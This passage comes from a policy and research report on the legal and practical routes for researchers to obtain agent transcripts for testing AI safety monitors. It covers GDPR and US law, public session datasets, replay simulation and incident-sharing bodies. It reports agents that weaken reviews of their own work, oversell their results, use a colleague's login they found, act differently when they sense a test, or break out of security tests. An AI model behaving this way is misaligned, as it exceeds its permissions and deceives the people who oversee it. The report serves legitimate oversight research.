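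Only genuine research benefits, and in announcing the draft, the EDPB (2026) listed six factors for identifying it: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability and transparency, autonomy and independence, the aims of the work, and its potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways. A project that satisfies all six counts as research unless there is reason to think otherwise. If it doesn't, the people running it have to justify calling it research. An outside study of a monitor should do well on these factors if it has a written protocol, an ethics review and freedom to publish, but a contract that let the provider veto publication would weaken its case. A provider's private tuning of its own classifier probably isn't research, but it may not need to be if the privacy notice already lists safety testing as a purpose.

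A private company's most likely legal basis is legitimate interest. The company must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' interests do not outweigh it. The EDPB accepts that research, commercial or not, can be a legitimate interest, and that controllers can often give it considerable weight.

Necessity is the easiest requirement for a study design to get wrong. Reading private sessions would be hard to justify for measuring coverage, which needs only counts, and easiest to justify for measuring the miss rate on all harms, which needs the most reading. Even then, the GDPR requires the study to use no more personal data than it needs. Using an AI judge to reduce how much human reviewers read therefore helps legally as well as practically, although running the judge on the sessions still counts as processing.

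#### Health, religion and other sensitive subjects

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, trade union membership and a few other matters. Agent traffic will contain all of these. A provider cannot easily separate out the sensitive sessions, because it would have to read every session to find them. The EDPB notes that a controller must treat a mixed dataset as sensitive when it cannot process the parts separately, so a large random sample of agent sessions is probably sensitive as a whole.

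A legitimate interest is not enough to process special category data, such as health information. The EDPB describes three possible routes for research: a national or EU law that permits it with suitable safeguards, the person's explicit consent, or the person having plainly made the information public. Users could consent to the use of what they reveal about themselves, but they cannot consent for a patient whose email is in their inbox, and that patient has not made anything public.

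That leaves national law, which varies by country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits research on sensitive data without consent if the controller's interest considerably outweighs the person's. UK law permits it if the research is in the public interest and meets certain safeguards. A study across several EU countries may have to satisfy each country's rules. In a country without such a law, it may have to leave out sessions that contain sensitive information about other people. This would bias the results if, as seems likely, agents make different mistakes in medical or legal work than in other work.

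#### People who appear in tool results

People mentioned in an inbox or a customer database have the same GDPR rights as the account holder. A controller that obtains someone's data from another source normally has to inform that person. The GDPR makes an exception, particularly for research, where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider that relied on the exception would still have to protect these people in other ways, for instance by publishing a notice about the study.

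The exception seems sound for a monitor test, perhaps more so than for most research. Notifying people would mean extracting their names and addresses from transcripts, which would intrude on them more than the study does. The argument works only if the researchers do not need to know who these people are. Researchers labelling an agent's deletion of a shared folder need to know whether the folder's owner agreed to the deletion, but they rarely need the owner's name.

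### Business customers' traffic

When a company such as Garner Health gives an agent to its employees, the usual contract makes the company the controller and the AI provider its processor. The GDPR then allows the provider to use the transcripts only on the company's documented instructions. If the provider decides on its own to use them for research, the law treats it as a controller that has to justify its own processing. The research presumption does not help the provider, because it benefits the organisation entitled to decide how to use the data.

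So an outside test on business traffic usually needs every deployer's agreement. A provider could put that permission in its standard terms, but large customers negotiate their contracts and may strike it out. Even if Garner agreed, its permission might not cover data it holds for others.

This limits what a study can measure. The sessions a provider can most easily open to research come from consumers, particularly those who have opted in to other uses of their data. Companies with strict contracts are probably the ones whose agents work on live databases and customer records. A miss rate measured on the consumer sessions may be a poor estimate of the rate on these companies' sessions, and statistical weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether. The deployer has the right to examine its own traffic, subject to its duties to employees and customers, so it may be easier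 for the deployer to run the test itself.

Under EU rules, letting a researcher in the US view European users' transcripts on a screen counts as sending the data abroad, even if no file leaves the server. The provider then also needs one of the approved arrangements for transfers. In April 2026, the EDPB added one by recognising Europrivacy, a certification scheme that organisations outside Europe can join to receive data.

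### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Two of the changes are relevant to monitor tests. First, the Commission wanted to specify that data is not necessarily personal for everyone just because someone could identify the individual (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Critics, including the EDPB, feared that this would narrow the concept of personal data. The second change would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

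National governments agreed on their own position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the new definition of personal data and kept the existing one, with added wording on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they support a principle-based definition of research and exemptions from some obligations for researchers. They also attached safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. That exception might help a provider that tests its own monitor, depending on the final text.

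None of this is law yet. The EU institutions cannot begin negotiations until the European Parliament agrees on a position, and *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest political group was divided. A study that starts now should plan for the existing GDPR. It would lose little by doing so, because the ruling in *EDPS v SRB* already gives recipients of well-protected data much of what the Commission's definition offered.

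### Disclosing transcripts in the United States

The main US obstacle to disclosure may be the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with certain exceptions. For example, a company can disclose contents if the sender or recipient consents, or if it must do so to run the service or protect its property. There is no exception for research. A person harmed by a violation can sue, and the Act sets a minimum of $1,000 for anyone entitled to damages, so a mistake involving 10,000 users could cost $10 million.

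Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and lawyers dispute whether it covers them. The Act distinguishes two types of service. An electronic communication service lets users send and receive messages, as email does. Someone who chats with an AI model isn't sending a message to another person, so the provider can argue that it is the recipient and may therefore consent to disclosure. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, which fairly describes an agent that sorts a user's files. But the Act protects that data only if the provider isn't allowed to access it for any other purpose. A provider whose terms let it use transcripts for training can argue that this protection doesn't apply. The protection may well apply if the provider has promised business customers never to train on their transcripts.

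On this reading, the Act is more likely to protect an agent's transcripts the more private the provider has promised to keep them. That would be reasonable, but researchers need the opposite. The provider's "recipient" argument is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. An email that an agent copies from an inbox was sent between two other people, and it is hard to see how the AI company became its recipient.

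A cautious study would assume that the Act applies and either get users' consent or leave the contents with the provider. The Act is less strict about records about communications than about their contents, and lets a provider give those records to anyone except a US government body. Counts of actions and flags should qualify as records, and they are enough to measure coverage. Researchers at state universities would first need to check whether their university counts as part of the government, as it may. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to protect companies that exchange details of attacks, a much narrower category than whole user sessions.

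The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets federal rules for health records held by healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them. If a hospital's agent reads patient files, the AI company ordinarily has to sign a contract that limits what it may do with them. The company can pass identifiable records to researchers only if that contract allows it and either the patients authorise the disclosure or a review board waives the need for their authorisation. HIPAA does not cover what people tell a consumer chatbot about a diagnosis, though state laws may. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for instance, requires separate consent before a company shares such information.

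HIPAA also has its own standard for de-identified data. A company can meet it by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses and most dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA's restrictions don't apply to records that meet the standard, but those records may still be personal data in Europe, where removing a fixed list of identifiers doesn't by itself make data anonymous. Even in the US, removing the 18 identifiers isn't enough if the company actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone, and a long free-text session is likely to contain such details. For transcripts, expert certification therefore looks safer.

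### Forcing a company to open its data

So far, everything has depended on the provider's willingness. A researcher facing a refusal has few legal options.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act looks the most promising on paper. It lets approved researchers obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They apply to a national regulator, which makes the request on their behalf. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or companies' measures against them. A company can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for such requests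 took effect in October 2025.

A monitor test would fit Article 40 well if the article covered agents, because a monitor is a measure against risk. But an online platform, as the Act defines it, spreads its users' content to the public, and a private session with an agent does not. A chatbot that searches the web could more plausibly count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Researchers can get access to the data only if the Commission has designated the service, so they should check its list before applying. Even if the Commission designated a chatbot's search feature, the designation would probably not extend to a coding agent working in a company's repository.

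The EU AI Act applies more directly to agents but gives its powers to officials. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. It can also evaluate the models if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes simplifications that Parliament approved in June, which left the law's main provisions in place.

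The AI Office could presumably use these powers to obtain a provider's own figures for false alarms and misses. Whether it could demand customers' transcripts is much less clear, because the evaluation power concerns access to the model, including through its programming interface or source code. An outside researcher could take part only if appointed and would have to keep company information confidential.

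Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act uses that term only for grave outcomes such as deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. An agent that deletes a few code branches would not qualify. Researchers can therefore use incident reports to add some cases to a study of known harms, but not to measure a monitor's miss rate across all harms.

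In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows but does not require the government to set up a system for giving researchers access to online services. *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom, describes three options. The government could clarify what researchers may already do, for example with data that users donate. It could require companies to provide access themselves and have a regulator enforce this. Or it could create an independent intermediary that approves researchers and manages their access.

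Clarifying the rules would help with donated sessions but would not give researchers access to private traffic. Under a duty of direct access, the company would choose the data, so researchers could not insist on a random sample of unflagged actions. The most useful option for testing a monitor is a type of intermediary that Ofcom calls "notice to service". Researchers could request a specific dataset, including private data, and the intermediary would negotiate with the company and mediate disputes. Ofcom warns that intermediaries would be expensive and complicated, and doubts that any existing body has the necessary skills. Its report concerns services under the Online Safety Act, chiefly social media, search engines and pornography sites. Most agent sessions would fall outside that scope unless the government extended it.

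Courts can go further than any of these schemes, but only for the parties to a lawsuit. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts may use the conversations for the case but cannot pass them on to researchers. Still, the order suggests that a company can prepare private conversations for outside inspection on this scale.

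### Who may see what

| Who | What they may see | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own staff | Consumer transcripts | A compatible purpose, a legal basis and a clear privacy notice; a further legal ground for sensitive data |
| Provider's own staff | Business customers' transcripts | The deployer's instructions allow it |
| Deployer | Transcripts of its own agents | Its duties to employees, customers and anyone else in the data |
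| Contractor testing for the provider | The same transcripts as the provider | A processor contract; the transcripts remain personal data even without names |
| Independent researcher | Consumer transcripts | Research safeguards and a legal ground for sensitive data; in the US, users' consent if the Stored Communications Act applies |
| Independent researcher | Business customers' transcripts | The same, plus each deployer's agreement |
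| Independent researcher | US patient records | Patients' authorisation, a review board's waiver or de-identification to the HIPAA standard, and a contract that permits the disclosure |
| Independent researcher | Counts and error rates | Nobody can work out an individual's data from them; extra limits for US government bodies |
| Researcher approved under the Digital Services Act | Non-public data from a designated platform or search engine | A study of systemic risk; probably excludes coding agents |
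| EU AI Office and its appointed experts | Company documents, test results and the model | A formal request or evaluation; access to users' transcripts is doubtful |
| UK researchers | Data covered by any access scheme the government creates | Regulations under the 2025 Act |
| Anyone | Anonymous data | Nobody with access is reasonably likely to identify a person; deployers' and providers' secrets still need protection |

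## Using public, consented and replayed traffic first

Data protection law lets researchers read private sessions only if their study needs them, so they should first find out how much they can learn without any. That depends on what they want to claim. A convincing set of failures is enough to show that a monitor can fail, and Ji and colleagues collected one for auto mode in a test environment. But researchers who want to measure how often a monitor fails for a provider's customers need data that resemble those customers' sessions.

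A pilot on public sessions can show whether the difference between public and private traffic matters. Suppose the researchers would accept a monitor that flags fewer than 2% of harmless actions, and it flags 0.4% of those in public sessions. The monitor would fail only if its false alarm rate were at least five times as high on private traffic. The study can stop there if the rates on public and private data usually differ by no more than a factor of two, but probably not if they can differ by a factor of ten.

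### WildChat

WildChat is the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected it by hosting two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account. In exchange for free access, they had to agree twice to the collection and public release of their conversations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The original release holds 1 million conversations from April 2023 to spring 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but omits conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026).

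The licence allows reuse with attribution. Ai2 used software to remove personal details and published users' IP addresses only in scrambled form. *WildFeedback* (2024) notes that the scrambled addresses could still be used to link conversations from the same person.

Ai2 warns that the service mainly attracted developers and other people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid elsewhere. Users also knew that strangers would read what they typed. In the larger release, nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and the average conversation had 1.7 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply).

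The bigger problem with testing an agent monitor on WildChat is that the chats contain hardly any agent actions, such as commands or file edits, for the monitor to check. The dataset is still useful for estimating how often models misbehave in conversation, and for trying out queries before a company runs them on its own data.

### Donated histories and opt-in settings

The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can share with researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through the survey platform Prolific and paid each $5 to share their conversations this way. The users shared 138,000 conversations dating from December 2022 to January 2026. These averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M, and health was the most common topic. Because people shared the conversations after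 having them, the study had little chance to influence what they wrote.

Donors are still a selected group. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and only four of the 300 donors were 65 or older. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their logs with users who declined. People who had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single were more likely to donate, while heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely. The analysis adjusts for these differences statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why people decline.

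*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. The 425 people who agreed to a follow-up donation used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't. But all of them had already taken part in an earlier round, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who refuse at the outset.

A donor's consent to share agent sessions would not cover their employer or the people whose messages are in their inbox. Promises to donors also limit how far others can check the labels. Karnam and colleagues will not share their data with third parties and will delete it within three years of the project's end, so nobody else can relabel it.

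Providers can get much larger samples from users whose privacy settings allow their conversations to be used for improving models. These samples exclude everyone who refuses, who may well be the people with the most sensitive work, and usually exclude business accounts too. If the monitor already runs on both the included and excluded conversations, the provider could measure part of this bias without reading any of them, by comparing how often the monitor flags each group.

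### Replaying private conversations with a new model

OpenAI has used conversations from such users to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations, and OpenAI picks user messages from them at random.
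2. OpenAI keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest, including the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply of its own.
4. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI judge grades each reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

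Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and OpenAI's API, as well as any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore cover only some consumer chats.

Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). Simulation looks better, but by less than the gap between these headline percentages. The two methods differed on only five cases, and three of those concerned extremism, where the usual test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation got 20 right and the usual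 test got 16.

For GPT-5.4, simulation also did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and warns that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

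Replay solves one problem with invented tests, which is that a model may behave unusually well when it believes it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it recognised nearly all traditional tests.

#### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model simulate the tool results. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

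A test of this method used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model had to pick the real ending of each session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might detect differences that this one missed. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, whereas a customer's session may depend on a private database that nobody can copy.

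Simulated agents are useful for testing a monitor because they can misbehave in realistic settings without hurting anyone. The provider could run its monitor on the simulated actions and have people label them.

### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether the public WildChat dataset could take their place. They drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. An AI judge graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rate of each kind with OpenAI's estimate from real ChatGPT traffic, which used at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

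Predictions from WildChat were typically off from the real rate by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. That is respectable for conversations two or three years old, about two thirds of which had no more than two user messages. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, recent private conversations gave better predictions, with an average error of a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

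In the invented month, a threefold error in either direction would put the base rate between about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 30,000, and the monitor's precision between 0.7% and 6%. A provider could tell from that range that most flags would be false alarms, but not how many reviewers to hire.

Predictions were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered closest to agentic use, with errors about 37 times larger than in the others. However, those six belong to a group of eight misalignment categories whose average error was only a factor of 3.6, so the two figures must come from different calculations, and a few extreme misses may dominate the larger one. A separate statistical measure also found predictions significantly worse for the six, so the gap seems real, though its size is uncertain.

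The six categories also differ from what an agent monitor is meant to detect. They include claiming to have finished work, promising to carry on in the background and making up facts, but not deleting a database or sending a file to the wrong place. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic sessions than Codex. WildChat's accuracy for coding agents is therefore unknown, and we have little reason to expect it to be good.

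#### What this means for monitors

The comparison measured how often models misbehave and didn't involve a monitor. A threefold error in that rate doesn't imply a threefold error in a monitor's miss rate, which might be nearly the same in public and private traffic or very different.

Sheahan and Carroll's method for validating WildChat would apply directly to monitors. A provider could run the same monitor on a public dataset and on its private traffic, label samples from both in the same way and publish the two sets of rates. Outsiders would then know how far to trust their own tests on the public dataset. The provider would need to repeat the comparison whenever the monitor or the traffic changed much.

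Only the provider can replay private conversations, but anyone who can pay for access to a model can replay WildChat, as Sheahan and Carroll did for 15 models from four companies. Outside judges usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning, but without it the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's real-world rates against the underlying conversations, so they have to trust the rates, along with OpenAI's filtering and its AI judge. Preregistration provides a partial check, because readers can compare the published rates with the filed forecasts. OpenAI publicly filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then revised them after release but before looking at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues also disclose that, after seeing the results, they corrected two errors that had favoured their method.

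### Public records of real coding agents

Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of agent sessions that are checked against private data in the same way. Several large datasets now exist, but little of this checking has been done.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions, and chosen to publish the logs. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, and about 69% of the data come from Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, contact details and login credentials.

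These developers are early adopters working on open-source code, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions also tend to be missing when the developer abandoned the agent's work, because Entire saves the log alongside the finished code. This matters for a monitor study because an agent that wrecked a project may have left no log.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) avoided that gap by collecting logs that GitHub displays publicly when its cloud agents work on public repositories. The dataset contains 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, including failed ones, with 28 million tool calls. Nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. Each session runs in a fresh, temporary environment, so the agent presumably has less to destroy than on a developer's own machine. The user's original request can also be hard to extract, and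 without it nobody can judge whether the user authorised an action.

The developers in *AgentLogs* never opted in. Richards and colleagues note that GitHub's policies allow the collection of public data, but those policies do not determine a European researcher's duties under the GDPR.

Other collections add less. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an early version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers exported to GitHub with a tool called SpecStory. The TraceLab dataset omits prompts and tool inputs, so a monitor has nothing to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports rejecting two other collections for a non-coding comparison. Public data includes almost no traffic from agents that handle email or customer records.

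Nobody appears to have validated any of these collections as thoroughly as OpenAI validated WildChat, but Baumann and colleagues compared some of their SWE-chat figures with an Anthropic study of private Claude Code use. The agents' turns were broadly similar in length, but agents in SWE-chat stopped to ask for clarification much less often. Such a difference could affect a monitor's miss rate, because an agent that doesn't ask is more likely to guess what the user has permitted.

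#### Finding harmful actions in public sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, describes a search for harm in 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. An AI judge looked for agents that weakened a check on their work, for instance by merging code without a required review. A second model challenged every verdict of severe misconduct. Severe cases made up 1.9% of sessions, or roughly 160. The agent seriously oversold its success in 1.8% of sessions, some of which may also be among the severe cases.

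Anyone can inspect the 160 cases, and there are about three times as many of them as the 52 Anthropic used to measure auto mode's 17% miss rate. But a single user accounted for almost half of the 160, which limits their variety. Transluce also found that transcripts often lacked the information needed to judge severity, such as the rest of the code. The overselling cases would not help test auto mode's classifier as originally designed, because its input didn't include what the agent told the user.

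Researchers who need more examples of harmful actions can produce them by continuing real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through and had an AI model simulate the user and the tools from that point on. The simulator steered each agent into one of three tempting situations. In one, the agent's login fails, but a nearby file contains a colleague's working login. Agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the agent's model.

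A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the sessions they came from, though the test covered only ten source sessions. Scenarios built from scratch with the same method looked clearly less realistic. Because the situations are staged, the continuations can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but they provide harmful actions with a believable history. A monitor's miss rate on them should be more informative than its miss rate on wholly invented attacks.

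### Which measurements these sources support

| Measurement | Public agent sessions | Deployment simulation by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Yes, for open-source coding | Possible, if the simulated tools are realistic |
| Miss rate on known harms | Yes, for a narrow range of harms | Possible, using harms that the new model commits |
| Miss rate on all harms | Partly, with a great deal of labelling | Partly, but not for very rare harms |
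| Coverage | No | No |
| Variation | Across repositories, agents and months | Across whatever traffic the provider replays |

On SWE-chat's 2 million tool calls, a monitor with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would raise about 8,000 flags, more than enough to measure that rate. Researchers should spread the sample they label across repositories so that one busy project doesn't dominate. They should also use sessions recorded after the monitor's release, in case the provider tuned it on the older ones.

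Public sessions remove the privacy obstacle to measuring the monitor's misses, but measuring them still takes labour. If harm were as common in SWE-chat as in the invented month, about 200 of its tool calls would be harmful, and the monitor would miss 34 of them.

Running a company's monitor on old sessions can also be difficult. If the monitor works only inside the live product, researchers have to recreate each session, and few sessions can be recreated. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) narrowed 8,866 SWE-chat sessions to 206, from 13 developers, excluding sessions for reasons such as missing files, private dependencies or no substantial code edits. It would be simpler for the provider to run its monitor on the public transcripts and publish every verdict. Anyone could then check the labels, and no customer's session would leave the company.

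Coverage still requires the provider's own logs, and variation across public repositories is a poor predictor of the differences between businesses. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026, about 20 times as many as *AgentLogs* collected in 16 months, but according to *AgentLogs*, it published only aggregate figures.

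## Sharing incidents through sector bodies

Public sessions come mostly from programmers working on open code. Many of the failures that matter most to businesses happen in private sessions, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish it. Banks, hospitals and water companies have long had the same problem with cyberattacks. Many of them belong to an information-sharing body, often an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) in the US. Most ISACs serve a single sector.

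### How a report reaches other members

Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment that installs malware. The bank belongs to its sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), so it has agreed to confidentiality rules. Its security team sends the ISAC the sender's address, a description of what the malware did, and the attachment's hash, a short string computed from the file that identifies exact copies. The team leaves out the employee's name because other banks can block the file without it.

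The team also attaches a handling label. Many bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels range from red, which limits sharing to named recipients, through amber and green to clear, which allows publication. The ISAC's analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send the report to the other members, whose software can then block the file.

Standard formats speed up sharing and protect privacy. The US homeland security and justice departments' *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) recommends forms with fixed fields for items such as web addresses and file hashes, which leave less room for personal details. The US government runs an automated exchange that uses standard formats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), each participant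 connects a server to its own security equipment, and the government's server sends new threat indicators to that server. Most of these indicators come from government agencies.

An agent monitor's mistakes do not fit such forms. Another bank may well receive the same malicious file, but no other company will see an agent delete the same folder after the same request. Other companies need to recreate the situation, including enough of the user's request to show what the user had permitted, and fixed fields tend to exclude that detail.

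### The AI bodies in December 2026

| Body | State | Would it accept a monitor's miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Operating among member companies | Possibly, as a weakness in a model |
| AI-ISAC | Planned | Not yet decided |
| US coordination group | Set up in July 2026 | Probably not |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Draft proposal | Yes, for some kinds of incident |

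The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, threats, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes improving their monitoring systems and designing evaluations.

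*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The update gives no numbers, and it is unclear whether members share monitor failures. The vulnerability category includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". That could include a flaw that leads an agent to delete the wrong code branch, but all the Forum's examples in this category are attacks.

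The White House proposed the AI-ISAC in its 2025 AI strategy and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" in February 2026, with no launch date. The government does not appear to have announced a launch since.

According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the coordination group brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. That purpose would not cover an incident in which an agent exceeded a user's instructions.

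SAFE comes closest to what a monitor study needs. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, drafted it after agents broke out of security tests and into real companies' systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report events such as an AI system entering a third party's system without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, tool calls and permissions involved.

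Members would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on remediation within 90 days.

Under the draft, members would report unintended incidents as well as deliberate ones, so SAFE would cover some cases with no attacker. But the main reportable events concern third parties' systems and confidential information, so an agent that deleted its user's database might not qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the recent break-ins, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft.

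SAFE also has no legal safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from penalties over what they report. Its backers compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots and others. But under that system, the US aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose another body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, and a standard format for security alerts about agents. Their plan focuses on agents that carry out cyberattacks, so it would be of little help to a study of ordinary agents that overstep their limits.

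### What US law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share a "cyber threat indicator" with one another or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose, despite any other law, which would include the Stored Communications Act. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limit indicators to information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A description of how an agent got past a monitor could qualify, but most of the session transcript would not.

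Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it directly relates to a threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows the company to do this by hand or with software. This is much easier than making data anonymous, because a company can comply even if it leaves in a detail it didn't recognise as personal.

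In return, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving indicators in line with the Act. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, which matters when the members are competitors. Handling labels have legal force too, because the Act requires recipients to obey any lawful restriction the sharer sets.

These protections cover only the sharing of information about an incident, so a customer whose data an agent leaked could still sue over the leak. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves contracts in force, so a provider that has promised a deployer confidentiality still needs the deployer's agreement to share. The Act also does not change a company's obligations to European users under the GDPR.

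Companies also cannot be sure the Act will stay in force. It originally ran for ten years and has since lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill later moved the expiry to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

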